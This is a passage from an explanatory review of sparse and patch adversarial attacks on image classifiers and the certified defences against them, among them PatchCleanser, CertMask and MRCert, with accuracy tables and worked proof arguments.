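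Xu and colleagues ran smaller tests of StrAttack on defended models in 2018. It always succeeded against defensive distillation. This training method makes the logits larger but barely changes their relative values, and StrAttack's loss depends on those relative values. Retraining an MNIST network on 9,000 adversarial examples did not stop StrAttack, but it raised the average perturbation length for random targets from 2.16 to about 2.6. Retraining on StrAttack examples gave almost the same protection as retraining on examples from the dense Carlini–Wagner attack.

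Full adversarial training on MNIST worked better, but only when the changes to each pixel were small enough. StrAttack fooled that model on 10% of images when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, and on 99% when the limit was 0.4. Two dense attacks had similar success rates but changed more than twice as many pixels.

### Training on sparse attacks

Zhong and Liu ran Sparse-PGD during training, for only 20 iterations per batch. Their best CIFAR-10 model also uses TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between the model's predictions on clean and altered images. The model labelled 89.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.9% for an ordinary model, and 61.7% of images when the combined attack changed 20 pixels.

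The best training budget was 120 pixels, six times the test budget. Training with 20 pixels left 34.0% accuracy under the 20-pixel attack, and training with 200 left 55.5%. Choosing at random between the projected and unprojected versions of Sparse-PGD for each batch gave 61.7% accuracy, while using only one version gave about 40%.

Zhong and Liu tested whether this protection extends to blocks by comparing models trained on perturbations of scattered pixels with models trained on the same kind of block perturbation used in the test. The table gives accuracy under projected Sparse-PGD.

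| Test images | Blocks changed in the test | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on such blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One row | 54.6% | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two 3×3 patches | 46.9% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | One 5×5 patch | 26.7% | 56.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | One row | 65.8% | 76.6% |
| ImageNet-100 | Two 10×10 patches | 10.6% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | One 14×14 patch | 15.4% | 41.2% |

Protection against scattered pixels also helps a lot against rows, perhaps because a row too spreads its changes across the image, but it helps much less against square patches. Training on blocks reduced clean accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10, where those models scored between 87.9% and 89.5%. On ImageNet-100 they scored 80.0% to 81.6%, compared with 83.0% for the ordinary model.

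Zhong and Liu tested each block-trained model only on the kind of block it was trained on, so the results do not show whether it would resist scattered pixels or blocks of another shape. For two 3×3 patches, they also compared two ways of enlarging the training budget. Accuracy under the combined attack was 72.3% after training on more patches and 67.9% after training on larger patches with a similar total number of pixels.

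Sadiku and colleagues suggest using GSE's examples for adversarial training. They report that GSE takes 3.18 seconds per image on ResNet50, so a single pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 47 days on one graphics processor. Reducing the iterations from 200 to 20 might cut this to five days, but would also weaken the attack.

### Voting on strips

All these accuracies are upper limits, whereas a certified defence gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation of a stated kind can change the classifier's prediction. Certified patch defences usually assume that the attacker can put anything inside the patch, so their guarantees also cover a faint perturbation confined to the same area.

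*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a vote in which a patch can affect only some of the votes. The classifier predicts a label from one vertical strip of the image at a time. The strip moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edge, so a 32-pixel-wide image produces 32 votes. The final prediction is the label with the most votes.

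If a strip is $b$ pixels wide and a patch is $m$ pixels wide, the patch touches at most

$$m+b-1$$

strips. With 4-pixel strips, a 5-pixel patch touches 8 of the 32. At worst, the attacker moves all 8 votes from the winning label to the runner-up, which closes a gap of 16. A lead above 16 votes is therefore safe. For example, a result of 25 to 7 can shrink to 17 to 15, but a result of 24 to 8 can become a tie.

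Two separate patches can touch 16 strips, so the lead would have to exceed 32 votes. Even a unanimous vote gives a lead of 32, which the attacker could turn into a 16–16 tie. Two patches placed one above the other would touch only 8 strips, but the proof has to cover the worst placement.

Narrower strips make a certificate for two patches possible in principle. With strips one pixel wide, two 5-pixel patches touch 10 strips, so a lead above 20 is enough. But the classifier would have to recognise the object from a single column of pixels.

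Each vote can also be based on a square block instead of a strip. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) explains that an $m \times m$ patch then touches at most $(m+b-1)^2$ of the $b \times b$ blocks. An 11×11 block shows nearly as many pixels as a 4-pixel strip of a 32×32 image. Two 5×5 patches can touch 450 of the 1,024 possible blocks, so the lead must exceed 900 votes. Such a lead is possible but demanding, and voting with blocks takes 32 times as many classifications as voting with strips. On a 224×224 image, checking every block position would take 50,176 classifications.

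Showing the classifier so little of the image lowers its accuracy even without an attack. In the comparison in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Levine and Feizi's defence labelled 44.4% of clean ImageNet images correctly and certified 14.0% against a patch covering 2% of the image. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that using vision transformers to classify the strips raised these figures to 69.3% and 38.3%.

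### Covering the patch with masks

PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, hides the patch while showing the classifier most of the image. It uses a set of masks large enough, and placed closely enough, that at least one covers the patch wherever it lies. The defender first classifies the image under each mask. If all the answers agree, the defender accepts that answer. If not, the defender takes each mask that gave a minority answer, adds each of the other masks in turn, and classifies the image again. If a minority answer stays the same under all these additions, the defender accepts it. Otherwise, the defender accepts the majority answer.

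The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask that covers it still gives the correct label, so the masks can never all agree on a wrong one. Adding any second mask leaves this label unchanged, because with the patch covered, the image is the same as the clean image under those two masks. If another first mask gives a wrong label, one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label, so the defence rejects the wrong one.

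On ImageNet, *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports 83.9% clean accuracy for PatchCleanser and 62.1% certified accuracy against one square patch covering 2% of the image. On CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch, Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracies of 78.8% with a ResNet and 89.1% with a vision transformer. Zhong and Liu's model, trained on 5×5 patches that also cover 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, kept at most 56.0% accuracy. Part of the gap arises because PatchCleanser's networks were pretrained on ImageNet. PatchCleanser's masking also takes far more computation than running an adversarially trained model once.

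PatchCleanser works with any classifier, but it certifies few images if the classifier often misclassifies masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied it to two ordinarily trained traffic-sign models and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training the models on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy under the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. These results come from 2,000 test images and one training run per model. Each image needed 666 classifications, which matches 36 single masks and their 630 pairs.

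CertMask has the highest published figure for a single patch, 75.5% on ImageNet with a 2% patch, but its decision rule leaves a gap in the proof. It places the masks so that exactly $k$ of them cover any possible patch, and applies them one at a time. If the predictions disagree, it returns the label that appears exactly $k$ times, or the majority label if no label does.

Suppose six of 20 masks cover the patch, and those six views give the correct label, "dog". If the patch changes the label of the other 14 views to "cat", the rule correctly returns "dog". But if one of those 14 views still gives "dog", there are seven "dog" labels and 13 "cat" labels. No label appears exactly six times, so the rule returns "cat". Lyu and colleagues prove that the masks cover every patch, but their theorems do not exclude this case. The 75.5% is therefore not a proven lower limit, whereas PatchCleanser's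 62.1% is.

### More than one patch

PatchCleanser's guarantee assumes one patch of a known maximum size. Zhou and colleagues explain that to handle two patches, the classifier must give the correct label under every combination of four masks. With 36 masks, there are 58,905 sets of four, compared with 630 pairs, and each set of four hides more of the image.

In practice, a defender receives an image that may already contain a patch and wants to know whether the recovered label is reliable. Zhou and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser's test always fails on an image if a patch has changed the classifier's answer, even when the clean version passed. Their defence, MRCert, addresses this by first testing whether the image appears to have been attacked, then choosing the number of masks based on the result.

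If a clean image passes all the four-mask tests, MRCert recovers its label after any single patch is added and can certify the patched image against a second patch. Adding one patch and then another can produce any two-patch image, so the share of correctly labelled images that pass is a certified accuracy against two patches. The same reasoning applies to VOT, a voting defence that Zhou and colleagues tested for comparison. PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser. The table gives their results on ImageNet images of 224×224 pixels.

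| Defence | Clean accuracy | One 16×16 patch | One 32×32 patch | Two 16×16 patches | Two 32×32 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81–82% | 63.5% | 53.4% | – | – |
| VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 30.5% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 39.5% | 38.7% | 15.6% |

MRCert can certify far fewer images against two patches than against one, especially when the patches are large. PatchCURE extended to two patches would have to pass the same four-mask tests as MRCert. Neither VOT nor PatchCURE certified any images against two patches of 48×48 pixels. Results are better on ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet, where MRCert certified 87.4% of images against two 16×16 patches and 66.7% against two 32×32 patches.

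*Filtered-ViT* (2025) proposes a defence against multiple patches and criticises voting-based certificates for relying on assumptions about patch size and placement. These assumptions can fail in medical images, for example, where irregular artefacts may overlap or appear in several regions.

Group-sparse attacks easily exceed these limits. On the ordinary ResNet50, GSE's untargeted perturbations averaged 8.42 clusters of about 190 pixels each, so a typical cluster would fit in a 16×16 patch only if it were compact. Extending the masking proof to eight such patches would require the classifier to give the correct label under every set of 16 masks. A 6×6 grid of 36 masks on a 224×224 image gives about 7.3 billion such sets, and some would hide at least two thirds of the image.
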